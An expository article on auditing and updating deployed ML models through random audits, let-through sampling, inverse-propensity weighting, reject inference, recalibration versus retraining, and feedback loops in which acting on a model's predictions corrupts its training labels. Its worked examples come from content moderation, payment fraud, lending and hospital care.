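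The ideal split of the sample between groups depends on error rates that the team doesn't yet know, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. A small pilot audit can supply rough figures. *CleanScore* (2026) adds that the team must set the split from the pilot and not change it after seeing the final results. *TS-Neyman* does adjust the split during sampling, but by a preset rule that keeps sampling groups whose spread is still uncertain.

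Using the model's own confidence to choose cases for review can undersample its confident mistakes. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) gives a formula for checking machine-made labels and warns that it understates the error on cases where the model is confident and wrong. For cases of equal size, the formula makes the chance of review proportional to √(f(1 − f)), where f is the model's probability. Suppose the model is 99% sure that posts with a certain dialect word break the rules, but half of them are harmless. The formula gives those posts about a seventh of the weight they should have. A team can guard against this by reserving part of the review budget for a random sample drawn without regard to the score.

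### How many audits, and how recent

Audits take reviewers away from other work, but they can also save work if they show that the model can safely decide some cases alone. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated this trade-off on public fraud datasets. The system could approve or block payments automatically only where recent random audits showed a low enough error rate, and people had to review everything else. In a set of online payments, when 5% were audited, people reviewed 27.0% of all payments, including the audits. Auditing 10% lowered the total to 23.2%, because the extra evidence let the model handle more cases. Auditing 30% raised it to 37.6% because of the added audit work.

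The number of audits needed depends on the permitted error rate. If the limit is 2% and the company wants 95% confidence, it needs 149 audits without an error for one test. If the error rate could have risen by one percentage point since the audits, the company needs 299. With a limit of 0.1% and no allowance for a rise, it needs 2,995.

Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. On the online payments, the model could decide 84.4% of cases alone if the error rate was assumed to be stable. That share fell to 5.4% if the error rate could rise each day by 2.5% of the limit (0.05 percentage points on a limit of 2%). A platform that sees new slang or a new type of scam every month therefore needs to audit continuously instead of running one large audit a year.

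### Posts that the model left up

Auditing removals can't find violations that the model missed, so a platform also needs a sample of the posts it left up. Violations are rare among those posts. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) describes a platform where violations could be as rare as one in 100,000. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain no violations about 90% of the time. The platform reported the upper end of the plausible range because an estimate of zero would have been misleading.

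Pinterest makes its samples more productive by drawing risky posts more often. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of all views that go to violating posts. The chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

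Suppose two posts each have 1,000 views, with risk scores of 0.9 and 0.01, and the constant added to each score is 0.001. The first post is about 82 times as likely to be sampled, so it gets 1/82 as much weight. The score affects which posts the system examines but never becomes their label. The constant ensures that even a post with a score near zero could be selected.

A language model labels the sampled posts, and Pinterest checks its labels against experts' answers. This makes daily measurement affordable, but false alarms can greatly inflate the measured share of violating views when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of the apparent violations are false. Dobi and colleagues report that the measured share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which supports sampling over relying on complaints.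 However, Pinterest keeps the absolute figures confidential.

### The payments that Stripe let through

Stripe learned why it needed a let-through sample when it trained its second fraud model. According to Manapat, the first model blocked every payment with a score above 50. A year later, the team trained a new model in the same way, with the same features, algorithm and amount of data, but it performed much worse, first on the validation data and then in production.

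Manapat says the drop was too large to be explained by criminals changing their methods, although they do change them. The first model had blocked the fraud it recognised, so those payments had no outcome and were missing from the second year's data. The new model had to learn mainly from fraud that the old one had missed. The team needed an estimate of what payments would have looked like if Stripe had blocked nothing.

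Its first solution was to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked. Manapat explains the calculation with made-up figures for a million payments:

| Score | Payments | Let through | Known fraud | Weight | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 high-scoring payments that went through, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision is 80%. Each of these payments represents 20 high-scoring payments, which gives an estimated 80,000 fraudulent payments above the threshold. The model therefore catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. Without the weights, the team would count only 4,000 of 14,000 known frauds above the threshold and conclude that recall was 29%.

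The next model trains on the payments that went through, weighted the same way, so the 5,000 represent the 95,000 blocked payments missing from its training data.

Letting through a flat 5% of blocked payments is wasteful, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud while one with a score of 51 could easily be legitimate. Stripe therefore moved to a curve that lets through many payments just above the threshold, fewer at 60 or 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. Manapat compares this to having a budget of $10,000 a month for deliberate losses. At $50 per fraud, that would cover 200 frauds, and the team would learn most by spending it where the model is least certain.

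With a curve, every payment gets its own weight, equal to one divided by its chance of going through. Manapat gives a small example with four payments that went through:

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

Under the current rule of blocking above 50, the blocked payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. The total weight of all fraud is 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. If the company raised the threshold to 62, precision would be 100% and recall would still be 83%. If it lowered the threshold to 40, precision would be 60% and recall 100%. Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but the company can use the same log to evaluate any number of thresholds or new models without running a separate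 experiment for each.

Manapat adds that the sampled events have to be independent. A criminal may try the same card ten times in a row, and letting through one of those attempts while blocking the others wouldn't show what would have happened without the model. Stripe would have to let through or block the whole payment session.

### What the weights can and can't repair

Statisticians call this method inverse-propensity weighting. Each observed case gets a weight of 1/p, where p is its propensity, or chance of selection. A payment with a 5% chance of going through appears in the data one time in 20 and gets a weight of 20 when it does, so on average it counts once. The audit weights of 34.4 and 58.62 work the same way.

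The recorded propensity has to match the actual probability that a payment goes through. Suppose the log records 5%, but a second fraud filter randomly blocks half of the payments chosen for release. The actual probability is then 2.5%, so each payment that goes through should get a weight of 40. A team that used a weight of 20 would estimate only half of the fraud above the threshold.

Weighting cannot correct for cases with a propensity of zero. If Stripe blocked every payment with a score above 90, it would have no outcomes to weight for those payments, and its log would look the same whether all of them were fraudulent or half were legitimate. The resulting uncertainty can be large in lending. The data in *Hidden Tails* (2026) include 53,367 loans that the online lender LendingClub issued in 2012 and 337,277 applications it rejected that year. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans,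 so the default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

A very small propensity avoids that problem but makes the estimate unstable. Suppose 1,000 payments score 100 in a 90-day period, all of them are fraudulent, and the company lets through one in 10,000. In about nine periods out of ten, none goes through, and the estimated number of frauds at that score is zero. In the tenth, one goes through and the estimate jumps to 10,000. The average over many periods is right, but individual estimates are far from 1,000. Manapat saw similar jumps in Stripe's rolling figures for precision and recall when a single heavily weighted payment entered or left the 90-day window.

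Dobi and colleagues monitor this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A thousand payments with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 10,000 have an effective sample size of about 1.2. The team can raise the lowest propensities, which lets more fraud through, or cap the weights. A cap of 100 would make the estimate steadier, but a payment that represents 10,000 would then count as only 100.

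### Random approvals and guessed outcomes in lending

Lenders have the same problem as Stripe, since they see repayment only from the applicants they accept. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusual data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

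Random approvals are expensive, so many lenders use reject inference, which means guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid and training on the guesses. Kozodoi and colleagues tested several methods on the random sample, measuring how often the model ranks a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one, where 50% is guessing. A model trained only on accepted applicants scored 79.8%. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad, the lending equivalent of counting every uncontested removal as correct, lowered this to 66.8%. Reweighting the accepted applicants gave 80.4%, and the best method, which guessed labels only for carefully selected applicants, reached 81.7%. They conclude that reject inference has only modest potential.

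*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a fraud model on blocked payments, using a newer model's scores to guess how risky each payment was. It reports better precision than the model in production, but cautions against treating the guesses as true labels. If the old model blocked payments because of something the newer one can't observe, the guesses may carry over the old model's bias.

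Letting a few cases through may cost lenders little. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) found in experiments on three lending datasets that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose the feedback loop at almost no cost. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the collector's score by about half a percent, though the researchers did not test the effect on cash from full settlements. These results cover only the lender's or collector's losses. A borrower approved at random may end up with a debt she can't repay, so a random approval needs a limit on the amount and some protection for her if she defaults.

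### When blocked cases have to stay blocked

Some cases are too dangerous to let through. A platform can't lawfully leave up a random share of child abuse images, and a hospital can't hide warnings about deadly drug interactions from one patient in 20. Other ways of getting labels for these cases each rely on an assumption that random sampling doesn't need.

An operator can delay the step that does the damage. A merchant might accept a suspicious payment but hold the parcel until the cardholder confirms the order. This assumes that the answer arrives before the delay ends and that the delay doesn't change it. Cardholders can take two months to notice a fraudulent charge, so holding a parcel for two days is useful only if someone asks the cardholder directly. Doctors use a similar delay when they can't justify a biopsy after a negative test. They follow the patient for a year or two and count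 a disease that appears in that time as a missed case. This assumes that the disease was already present at the test and that any disease present then would appear during the follow-up.

A new model run silently scores real cases, but its output affects nothing. If no model is in use yet, this is the best source of labels, because every case proceeds as it otherwise would and all the outcomes are visible. It is less useful once an older model is blocking cases. Suppose the old model blocks 100,000 payments, and the new one would block 90,000 of those and another 12,000 that the old one allowed. The company will see the outcomes of the 12,000. It will see the outcomes of the 10,000 that the new model would release only if they were in a let-through sample. A 5% sample would include about 500 of them.

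A second reader can label a blocked case without releasing it, by judging it without seeing the model's answer. For example, a trained specialist can check a random sample of removed images while all of them stay hidden. This method assumes that the file contains enough information to decide the case and that the reader doesn't share the model's mistakes. Both assumptions are plausible for a post or an X-ray. But a second loan officer can only predict again whether the applicant would repay. For a blocked payment, the reader could phone the cardholder and ask whether she tried to make the purchase, which is better evidence than the reader's opinion.

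Differences between decision-makers can also stand in for a random draw, as in the study that compared lenient and strict judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of a case to a person as an instrumental variable, which changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to two loan officers at random. The strict officer approves 50% of her applicants, and 5% of those approved default. The lenient officer approves 70%, and 8% of those approved default. Defaults are then 2.5% of all the strict officer's applicants and 5.6% of all the lenient officer's. The 3.1-point difference must come from the extra 20% whom only the lenient officer approves, so about 15.5% of them default.

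Comparing a lenient loan officer with a strict one requires that applicants are assigned to them at random, that the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, and that the officers affect repayment only through their decisions. The comparison also provides no information about the 30% of applicants whom both officers reject.

A company that uses one model for every case can vary some of its decisions by moving the threshold. If it raises the blocking score from 70 to 75 in June, it sees the outcomes of payments that score between the two. It can use them to estimate how many of the payments it blocked in that range in May were fraudulent, if the payments in the two months are alike. They may not be, because criminals who notice that more of their payments are succeeding may send more.

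## Putting the labels into the model

Once a team has checked its reviewers and audited some uncontested cases, it has labels it can use. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) sorts the ways of acting on experts' feedback by whether they change the training data, the loss function (the formula that training minimises) or the model's parameters. Some other methods change only how a system uses the model's output. A team with a batch of corrected decisions usually has five options.

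| Method | Labels it needs | When it suits | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | A small sample from both sides of it | The model removes too much or too little | Put cases in a better order |
| Recalibrate | A few hundred or thousand, drawn at random | The order is good but the probabilities are too high or too low | Put cases in a better order |
| Retrain with corrected rows | Many, including examples of each kind of mistake | The model misjudges a particular kind of case | Work reliably with few labels |
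| Train on preference pairs | Overrides that record what the person did instead | The system chooses among many possible actions | Use a rejection without an alternative |
| Add cases to a library | A few similar cases for each correction | The rules change often and similar cases recur | Decide cases unlike any in the library |

### Moving the threshold and recalibrating

Moving the threshold takes the least work and is the easiest change to reverse. In the earlier example, 20,000 of the platform's unappealed removals scored just above the threshold, and 5,000 of them were wrong. A higher threshold would keep those 5,000 harmless posts up, along with 15,000 that break the rules. The labels show this tradeoff, but the platform still has to decide whether to accept it.

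Recalibration corrects the probabilities. It works on the odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

new odds = A × (old odds)^b

The simplest version, called recalibrating the intercept, changes only A, which raises or lowers every prediction. A second version also fits b, which pulls extreme predictions towards the middle or pushes them outwards. Both versions keep the cases in the same order, so a platform that uses its scores only for a single cut-off could get the same benefit by moving the threshold. Recalibration is useful when a doctor reads the probability itself, or when several decisions depend on it.

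Neither method can correct the scores of posts containing the harmless dialect word that the example platform's manual lists as a slur. These posts score as high as posts containing real slurs, so any change to A or b shifts the scores of both kinds together.

### When recalibration beats retraining

Clinical researchers have compared recalibration with full retraining several times, and recalibration often works better when new labels are scarce. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a score from 14 answers that American students gave in 2015. The score estimates whether a student reported a suicide attempt in the past year. On four later surveys, it ranked students about as well as before, but in 2017 it predicted about 21% more attempts than students reported.

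With 250 labels from a later survey, about 19 to 27 of which were attempts, recalibrating the intercept gave better results than refitting the model in all 50 repetitions for each of the four surveys. Refitting also made the ranking worse. With 1,000 labels, intercept recalibration met the researchers' standard for accurate probabilities in 76% to 88% of repetitions, depending on the survey, compared with 22% to 70% for refitting. The model is a simple score that classifies attempts students had already made, so other models may need different numbers of labels.

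*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) makes 24 quarterly updates to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. In the table, ranking is the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better.

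| Update each quarter | Ranking | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 0.118 |
| Recalibrate the intercept on the newest quarter | 60.5% | 0.113 |
| Refit on the newest quarter | 57.0% | 0.118 |
| Refit on the newest quarter and seven older ones | 60.2% | 0.113 |

Refitting the model required estimating 15 parameters from about 60 deaths, while recalibrating the intercept required estimating only one. With seven quarters of older data, refitting performed as well as recalibrating, but no better.

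Recalibration doesn't reorder patients, however, so it can't restore a model's ranking of them once that deteriorates. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several retraining schedules. Without updates, the model's ranking score fell from 85.2% in 2019 to 79.9% in 2024. With weekly retraining, it was still 83.8% in 2024, and monthly retraining did about as well over the whole period.

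Updating a well-calibrated model can make it worse. In 2021 Ma and colleagues' score was already well calibrated, and small updates mostly added random error. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* also found, in a simulation with a constant event rate, that the updated models were less well calibrated than the one left alone. Errors can also change direction quickly. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict ad clicks, three models predicted too few clicks on the first two days of one test and too many on the fourth, so a correction based on the first two days would have made the fourth day's predictions worse.

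A team should therefore test the current model on a fresh random sample before choosing between recalibration and retraining. If the model still ranks cases as well as before but its average prediction is off, recalibration is enough. If the ranking has worsened, or the mistakes cluster in one kind of case, the team needs to retrain, with enough examples of that kind.

### Why a model trained on appeals overstates errors

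Contested cases are a poor sample for recalibration or retraining. If the example platform trains a model on its appeals to estimate the chance that a removal was wrong, the estimates will be far too high for ordinary removals, because 33% of appealed removals were wrong, compared with 10% of all removals.

The size of the distortion depends on how much appeal rates differ between wrong and right removals. Authors appealed 23% of the wrong removals (2,300 of 10,000) and 5.2% of the right ones (4,680 of 90,000). Wrong removals were therefore 4.4 times as likely to enter the training data, which multiplies the odds that a removal in the data was wrong by 4.4. To correct for this, the platform multiplies the predicted odds by 0.052 ÷ 0.23, or 0.226. A prediction of 50%, which is odds of 1, becomes odds of 0.226, or a probability of 18%.

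This is an intercept recalibration with A = 0.226, and it is correct only if the chance of appeal depends only on whether the removal was wrong. On the example platform, the chance of appeal also depends on the group. The correct factor is the appeal rate for right removals divided by the rate for wrong ones, which is 0.2 in group A (10% ÷ 50%) and 0.4 in group B (2% ÷ 5%).

| | Group A | Group B |
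|---|---|---|
| Model's average estimate for appealed removals | 35.7% | 21.7% |
| After multiplying the odds by 0.226 | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| After multiplying by each group's own factor | 10% | 10% |
| True share of all removals that were wrong | 10% | 10% |

With the single factor, removals in group B look about half as likely to be wrong as those in group A. The platform can use the random audit to calculate a separate factor for each group. But the same problem can recur within a group, for example if people appeal removed jokes more readily than removed arguments, and the platform can't calculate a factor for every kind of post.

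Weighting the rows avoids this. The platform can train on all the appeals with a weight of 1 and on the 2,000 audited removals with their sampling weights of 34.4 and 58.62, so that the rows together represent all 100,000 removals. Ma and colleagues similarly advise recording the chance of selection and weighting accordingly when a sample deliberately includes extra cases of a rare outcome. The drawback is that the heavily weighted rows dominate, so the 8,980 rows carry about as much information as 2,200 equally weighted ones, by the effective-sample-size formula.

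A compromise is to train on the appeals at a higher weight, which gives the model more examples of difficult posts, and then recalibrate it using only the random audit, checking each group separately.

### Mixing ratios and repeated appeals

A team that adds appeals to a random sample of removals has to choose how many to add. If appealing depended only on whether the removal was wrong, the distortion would grow with the share of appeals as follows:

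| Share of rows from appeals | Wrong removals among the rows | Factor that corrects the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1 |
| 10% | 12.3% | 0.79 |
| 25% | 15.7% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 21.5% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 33% | 0.23 |

The best ratio of old to new data depends on the system. Schnellinger and colleagues' refitted models improved as the share of old data rose from none to seven-eighths, but each quarter had very few deaths to train on. A platform with thousands of corrections a month can use a larger share of new rows.

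Card-fraud researchers have a way to set how much recent corrections count, regardless of how many there are. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) explains that investigators can check only a few suspicious payments quickly, and the labels for most payments arrive later. In a single pool, the few recent labels could have little influence among the many old ones. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) instead trains one classifier on the investigators' recent answers and another on the delayed labels, then takes a weighted average of their risk estimates. The weighting doesn't remove the bias in the recent corrections, because the first classifier still learns only from payments that raised an alert.

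Repeated appeals distort the mix in another way. Suppose one author in group A wrote 200 of the 1,600 wrongly removed posts that reviewers restored there, all copies of the same choir advert. Those posts make up an eighth of the corrections but give the model only one distinct example. The team can cluster posts by author and near-identical text, and give each cluster the weight of one post or a few. It should also keep each cluster entirely in either the training set or the test set, or near-copies of training posts will inflate the new model's test score.

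### Labels made under an old policy

A team with rows labelled under an old policy can judge each post again, drop the row, or keep the row if the team is sure the policy change doesn't affect it.

In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, a revised policy changed the labels of 10,000 of 50,000 posts, and the affected posts were hard to find. The revision introduced exemptions, for example for a factual discussion of one person that doesn't generalise to all men or all women. An exempt post can contain the same words as one that still breaks the rules, so searching for keywords isn't enough. Lu and colleagues also search for posts that resemble a few examples of the exemption, and moderators then decide which labels to change. The researchers store each version of the labels so that an auditor can see which rule each label was based on.

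Leaving old labels in place after a policy revision can hurt a model's performance. Lu and colleagues gave a language model similar past cases as examples and kept the old labels on those cases after the policy changed. The model's average precision fell from 64.9% to 54.1%. Without examples, it fell from 49.8% to 45.9%, so the revised policy was probably harder to apply, and the outdated labels may explain much of the remaining difference.

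Clinical recommenders have the same problem when a payment contract changes. Singh and colleagues say a team would have to retrain on data separated by contract or detect the change and partly restart the model. They leave open how much of the older data remains valid.

### Preference pairs from clinicians' changes

Singh and colleagues train the Bradley-Terry model on a pair of actions for each change a clinician makes. Their system recommends the action with the highest score. They would update the estimates of clinicians' skill weekly and the recommender monthly, because outcomes take time to arrive, and re-estimate both together every quarter. For the first four to eight weeks, the system would follow clinical guidelines and count all overrides equally.

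Their way of building pairs has a weakness that they don't discuss. When a clinician changes the dose, the pair is "5 mg over 10 mg", but when a clinician accepts the recommendation, the pair is "10 mg over no treatment". Suppose the system recommends 10 mg for 100 similar patients, and clinicians accept it for 90 and order 5 mg for the other 10. Contested cases are over-represented again, because the only pairs that compare the two doses are the ten that favour 5 mg. The model will therefore score 5 mg higher and begin to recommend it for all similar patients.

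Each acceptance should also count as evidence for 10 mg over 5 mg, but at a low weight because many clinicians accept without checking. At a weight of 0.3, the 90 acceptances count as 27 votes for 10 mg, against 10 votes for 5 mg, so the recommendation stays at 10 mg.

The capability weight β also needs care. Singh and colleagues put it inside the Bradley-Terry formula and also multiply each pair's contribution to training by it, so it acts roughly as its square. In the earlier example, 15 capable clinicians accepted a heart drug and 35 less capable ones overrode it. With weights of 0.86 and 0.44 counted as votes, the drug lost by 12.9 to 15.4. With squared weights, it wins by 11.1 to 6.8. Applying the weight twice can therefore change whether the correct recommendation survives.

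### Adding the case to a library

Lu and colleagues' system, CaseLaw, decides posts without a trained classifier. For each new post it works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the riskiest passages, the main claim and the topic. A second model turns these into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of past decisions.
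3. Each of them votes for its own label, if the new post is similar enough. The required similarity differs from case to case and is higher for cases whose risk is only implied.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies to vote, a person decides.

Both models stay fixed, and moderators correct the system by adding cases or changing their labels. A correction takes effect as soon as it enters the library, but if nine similar cases still carry the old label, they will outvote a single overturned removal, so moderators have to find and correct those too.

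The 20 senior moderators who labelled the first cases had to reach more than 95% agreement in double-blind checks of each batch, or label the batch again. Cases from daily operation first go into a separate store that the system doesn't consult. Moderators periodically judge a sample of a batch again under the current policy. If at least 95% of the recorded labels match the new judgments, the batch enters the library. Otherwise it stays out until someone corrects it.

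Lu and colleagues describe this gate but don't test it. The example platform's appeal decisions would fail it, since only 87% of them are right (6,052 of 6,980). The reversals that a second reviewer confirmed would pass, at 97%. The gate's strictness also depends on the sample size, which they don't give. With 100 checked cases, a batch in which 7% of the labels are wrong would pass about 29% of the time. Even a batch that is accurate enough to pass can bring in the model's remaining mistakes, along with any that the moderators share.

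On the posts about hostility between men and women, the library had an average precision of 84.6% and recall of 83.9%. After the policy revision, the library with updated labels still reached 82.9% and 82.8%. The fine-tuned model's recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, and its precision fell by about as much. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained that model on the revised labels. If they didn't, the comparison after the revision shows mainly that current labels work better than old ones. The comparison under the original policy is fairer, and the library led it by about seven points on both measures.

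Performance depends on which cases are in the library. Lu and colleagues kept the library at 40,000 cases, varied the mix, and measured the F-score averaged over the four risk levels.

| Library of 40,000 cases | Average F-score |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each label, no near-duplicates | 83.8% |
| Most common label twice as frequent as the rarest | 81.8% |
| Most common label eight times as frequent | 69.3% |
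| Half of the cases have near-duplicates | 76.3% |
| Three-quarters have near-duplicates | 69.5% |

The last result is worse than the 72.3% achieved with a library of only 5,000 cases, even though the larger library still had about 17,000 distinct groups of cases. The duplicates therefore made the results worse, probably because copies of one case can outvote better matches. The choir advert, for example, was added 200 times, so it could fill all 16 places for any post that resembled it.

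If the example platform added all its removals and counted silence as agreement, it would have about 42 "violates" cases for each "does not violate" case, far beyond the ratios that Lu and colleagues tried. Equal numbers may not be ideal either. Their measure counts every risk level equally, however rare it is, so it rewards balance more than would suit a platform where most posts are harmless.

### Fixes that break other cases

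A new model can correct the mistakes in its training data and make new ones on cases the old model handled well. The new mistakes matter most when people have learned where to trust the model. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example with 11 patients. The old model classified nine correctly and the new one ten. The new model fixed both of the old mistakes but misclassified a patient the old model had classified correctly, where a doctor would have had no reason to expect a mistake.

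The share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, here 8/9, is called backwards trust compatibility. It depends on the threshold, so Ötles and colleagues propose a version based on pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who didn't. Their version is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. A better overall ranking score does little to guarantee that this share is high. By their formula, an update that raises the score from 85% to 86% could still reverse about one in six of the pairs that the old model got right.

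They also add a penalty for such reversals to the loss function:

α × (usual loss) + (1 − α) × (penalty for reversed pairs)

A lower α protects more of the old model's correct answers. In a test on intensive-care records, the penalty raised the paper's compatibility measure by 0.019, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with choosing among ordinary updates. Ranking accuracy did not fall significantly.

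The penalty works only if the labels that define a correct answer are accurate. If the example platform labelled every removal "violates" unless a reviewer had overturned it, 8,160 wrong removals would count as cases that the old model got right, and the penalty would push the new model to repeat them. The platform should calculate the penalty only from posts that experts have judged.

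## Outcomes that change because people acted on the model

When people act on a model's output, they can change what happens next and make the label wrong, even if nobody misjudged the case. This is label contamination. Suppose an intensive-care model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. His doctors switch to palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of recovery, and he dies, so the prediction is recorded as correct. On another ward, a model correctly warns that a patient is getting worse. A doctor treats her in time and she recovers, so the warning is recorded as a false alarm. A model retrained on records like his will flag too many patients, and one retrained on records like hers will flag too few.

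### When people follow a wrong prediction

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the palliative-care case using the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of patients died. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train a model to predict death, and set the threshold so that it wrongly flags 20% of the patients who survived (its false-positive rate).
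2. Run it on a new batch of patients. Whenever it flags a survivor, change his label to "died", as if the doctors had followed the prediction.
3. Retrain with the altered records and reset the threshold to bring the false-positive rate back to 20%.
4. Measure the rate again on separate patients whose labels never change, then repeat from step 2.

When doctors followed every prediction, the false-positive rate on the separate patients kept rising, even though the team reset the threshold each time. A small example shows why. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive, and the first model flags 180 of them (20%). If the doctors follow every flag, the records show only 720 survivors, none of them flagged. To flag 20% of the recorded survivors again, the team has to lower the threshold until it catches another 144. The second model therefore flags 324 of the 900, or 36%. The third flags 49% and the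 sixth 74%, while the hospital's own records show 20% every time. (This assumes that the team uses only the newest records and that the model keeps ranking patients in the same order.)

The model also appears to improve. If it originally flagged 70 of the 100 patients who would have died anyway, and the records now show 280 deaths, 250 of them flagged, its recall seems to rise from 70% to 89%. Adam and colleagues suggest testing for such a jump after deployment as a sign of the loop. AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, is a poor way to detect it. In one of their simulations, AUC stayed steady while the false-positive rate climbed, because the order of the patients hardly changed.

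The researchers also simulated clinicians who followed the model between 50% and 90% of the time and otherwise used their own judgment. This partial trust slowed the rise, and how often the clinicians were wrong made little difference. In the small example, doctors who follow half of the flags turn 90 survivors into recorded deaths instead of 180.

In another version, trust fell as the model's false-positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose errors didn't show up in the clean data that set the level of trust. Real doctors would have even less evidence of the errors, since they see the contaminated records, in which the model looks better than it is. Automation bias could also keep their trust high.

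Retraining on all the data, including records from before the model's launch, slowed the rise, while retraining on the past year alone was among the worst options. Earlier research on the same hospital's data had recommended using only the past year because it helps a model adapt to change, but that advice assumes clean labels.

### Thresholds, simpler models and random corrections

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked for choices that slow the feedback loop. They assumed the worst case, in which every wrong flag becomes a wrong label, so their effect sizes are closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

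They found that the threshold that looks best at launch can be a bad long-term choice. On the intensive-care data, the threshold with the highest initial F-score wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A stricter one, which flagged 9%, had a slightly lower initial F-score but led to a better model after a few years of updates. When the false-positive rate was 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because it had enough capacity to fit the wrong labels closely. At 10% the difference was unclear. Frequent updates did no extra harm if the team kept all its old data, but did a lot of harm if it discarded older records as new ones arrived.

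Contaminated rows are difficult to find afterwards. The researchers tried three methods for spotting them, and none did better than chance on a credit dataset. Contaminated labels are harder to find than random errors because they match the model's predictions and so don't look out of place.

Correcting some errors at random worked better than expected. A model with a 20% false-positive rate, half of whose errors were corrected before they reached the labels, deteriorated less than a model with a stricter threshold and a 10% rate. Both produced about the same number of wrong labels at first. A stricter threshold removes only errors near the threshold, while random correction also removes some confident errors, which is another argument for random audits.

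Running a new model silently before launch can't reveal the feedback loop, because nobody acts on the output. Adam and colleagues suggest choosing a random share of patients and recording the clinician's opinion just before and just after she sees the prediction. They also suggest leaving cases out of training when the prediction seems unreliable.

### The same loop on a platform

In moderation, the loop can occur without any change in the world if the platform stores the model's verdicts as the truth. The example platform does this if it labels every removal "violates" unless a reviewer overturned it. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) explain in *Data Feedback Loops* how this can amplify a bias. Suppose a photo tagger can't distinguish female doctors from nurses, and two-thirds of the women in its training photos are nurses. Its best guess for every such photo is "nurse", so if users accept the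 tags and the company trains on them, a much larger share of the women in the next dataset will be labeled nurses.

They also prove a limit on how far the bias can drift from the original human labels:

largest drift = (m + k) / m × δ

Here m is the number of new cases that people label per round, k is the number that the model labels, and δ is the most that one round of training can add to the bias in its own data. Suppose each round on the example platform adds the 93,020 uncontested removals, and experts audit a random 2,000 of them. The multiplier is then 46.5, so if δ is half a percentage point, the bias could grow by up to 23 points. With 20,000 audits, the limit would be 2.3 points. The formula gives only an upper limit, and it assumes that the human-labelled cases are typical of the rest, so appeals don't count towards m.

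### When a warning prevents the harm

Suppose a hospital's model alerts doctors to 1,000 similar patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate if nobody acted. If the doctors prevent 10% of these deteriorations, 270 patients still deteriorate, and a model retrained on the new records learns a risk of 27%. If they prevent 50%, 150 patients deteriorate, and the retrained model learns a risk of 15%.

The hospital sends an alert when the predicted risk is 20% or more, so the alerts continue if the retrained model predicts 27% but stop if it predicts 15%. When they stop, doctors no longer act, and 300 of the next 1,000 patients deteriorate. The next retraining raises the predicted risk to 30%, which restores the alert and restarts the cycle. On average, 225 patients per 1,000 deteriorate, compared with 150 if the alert had stayed on. The alert disappears whenever treatment prevents more than a third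 of deteriorations, so an effective treatment is more likely to turn off the alert than a weak one.

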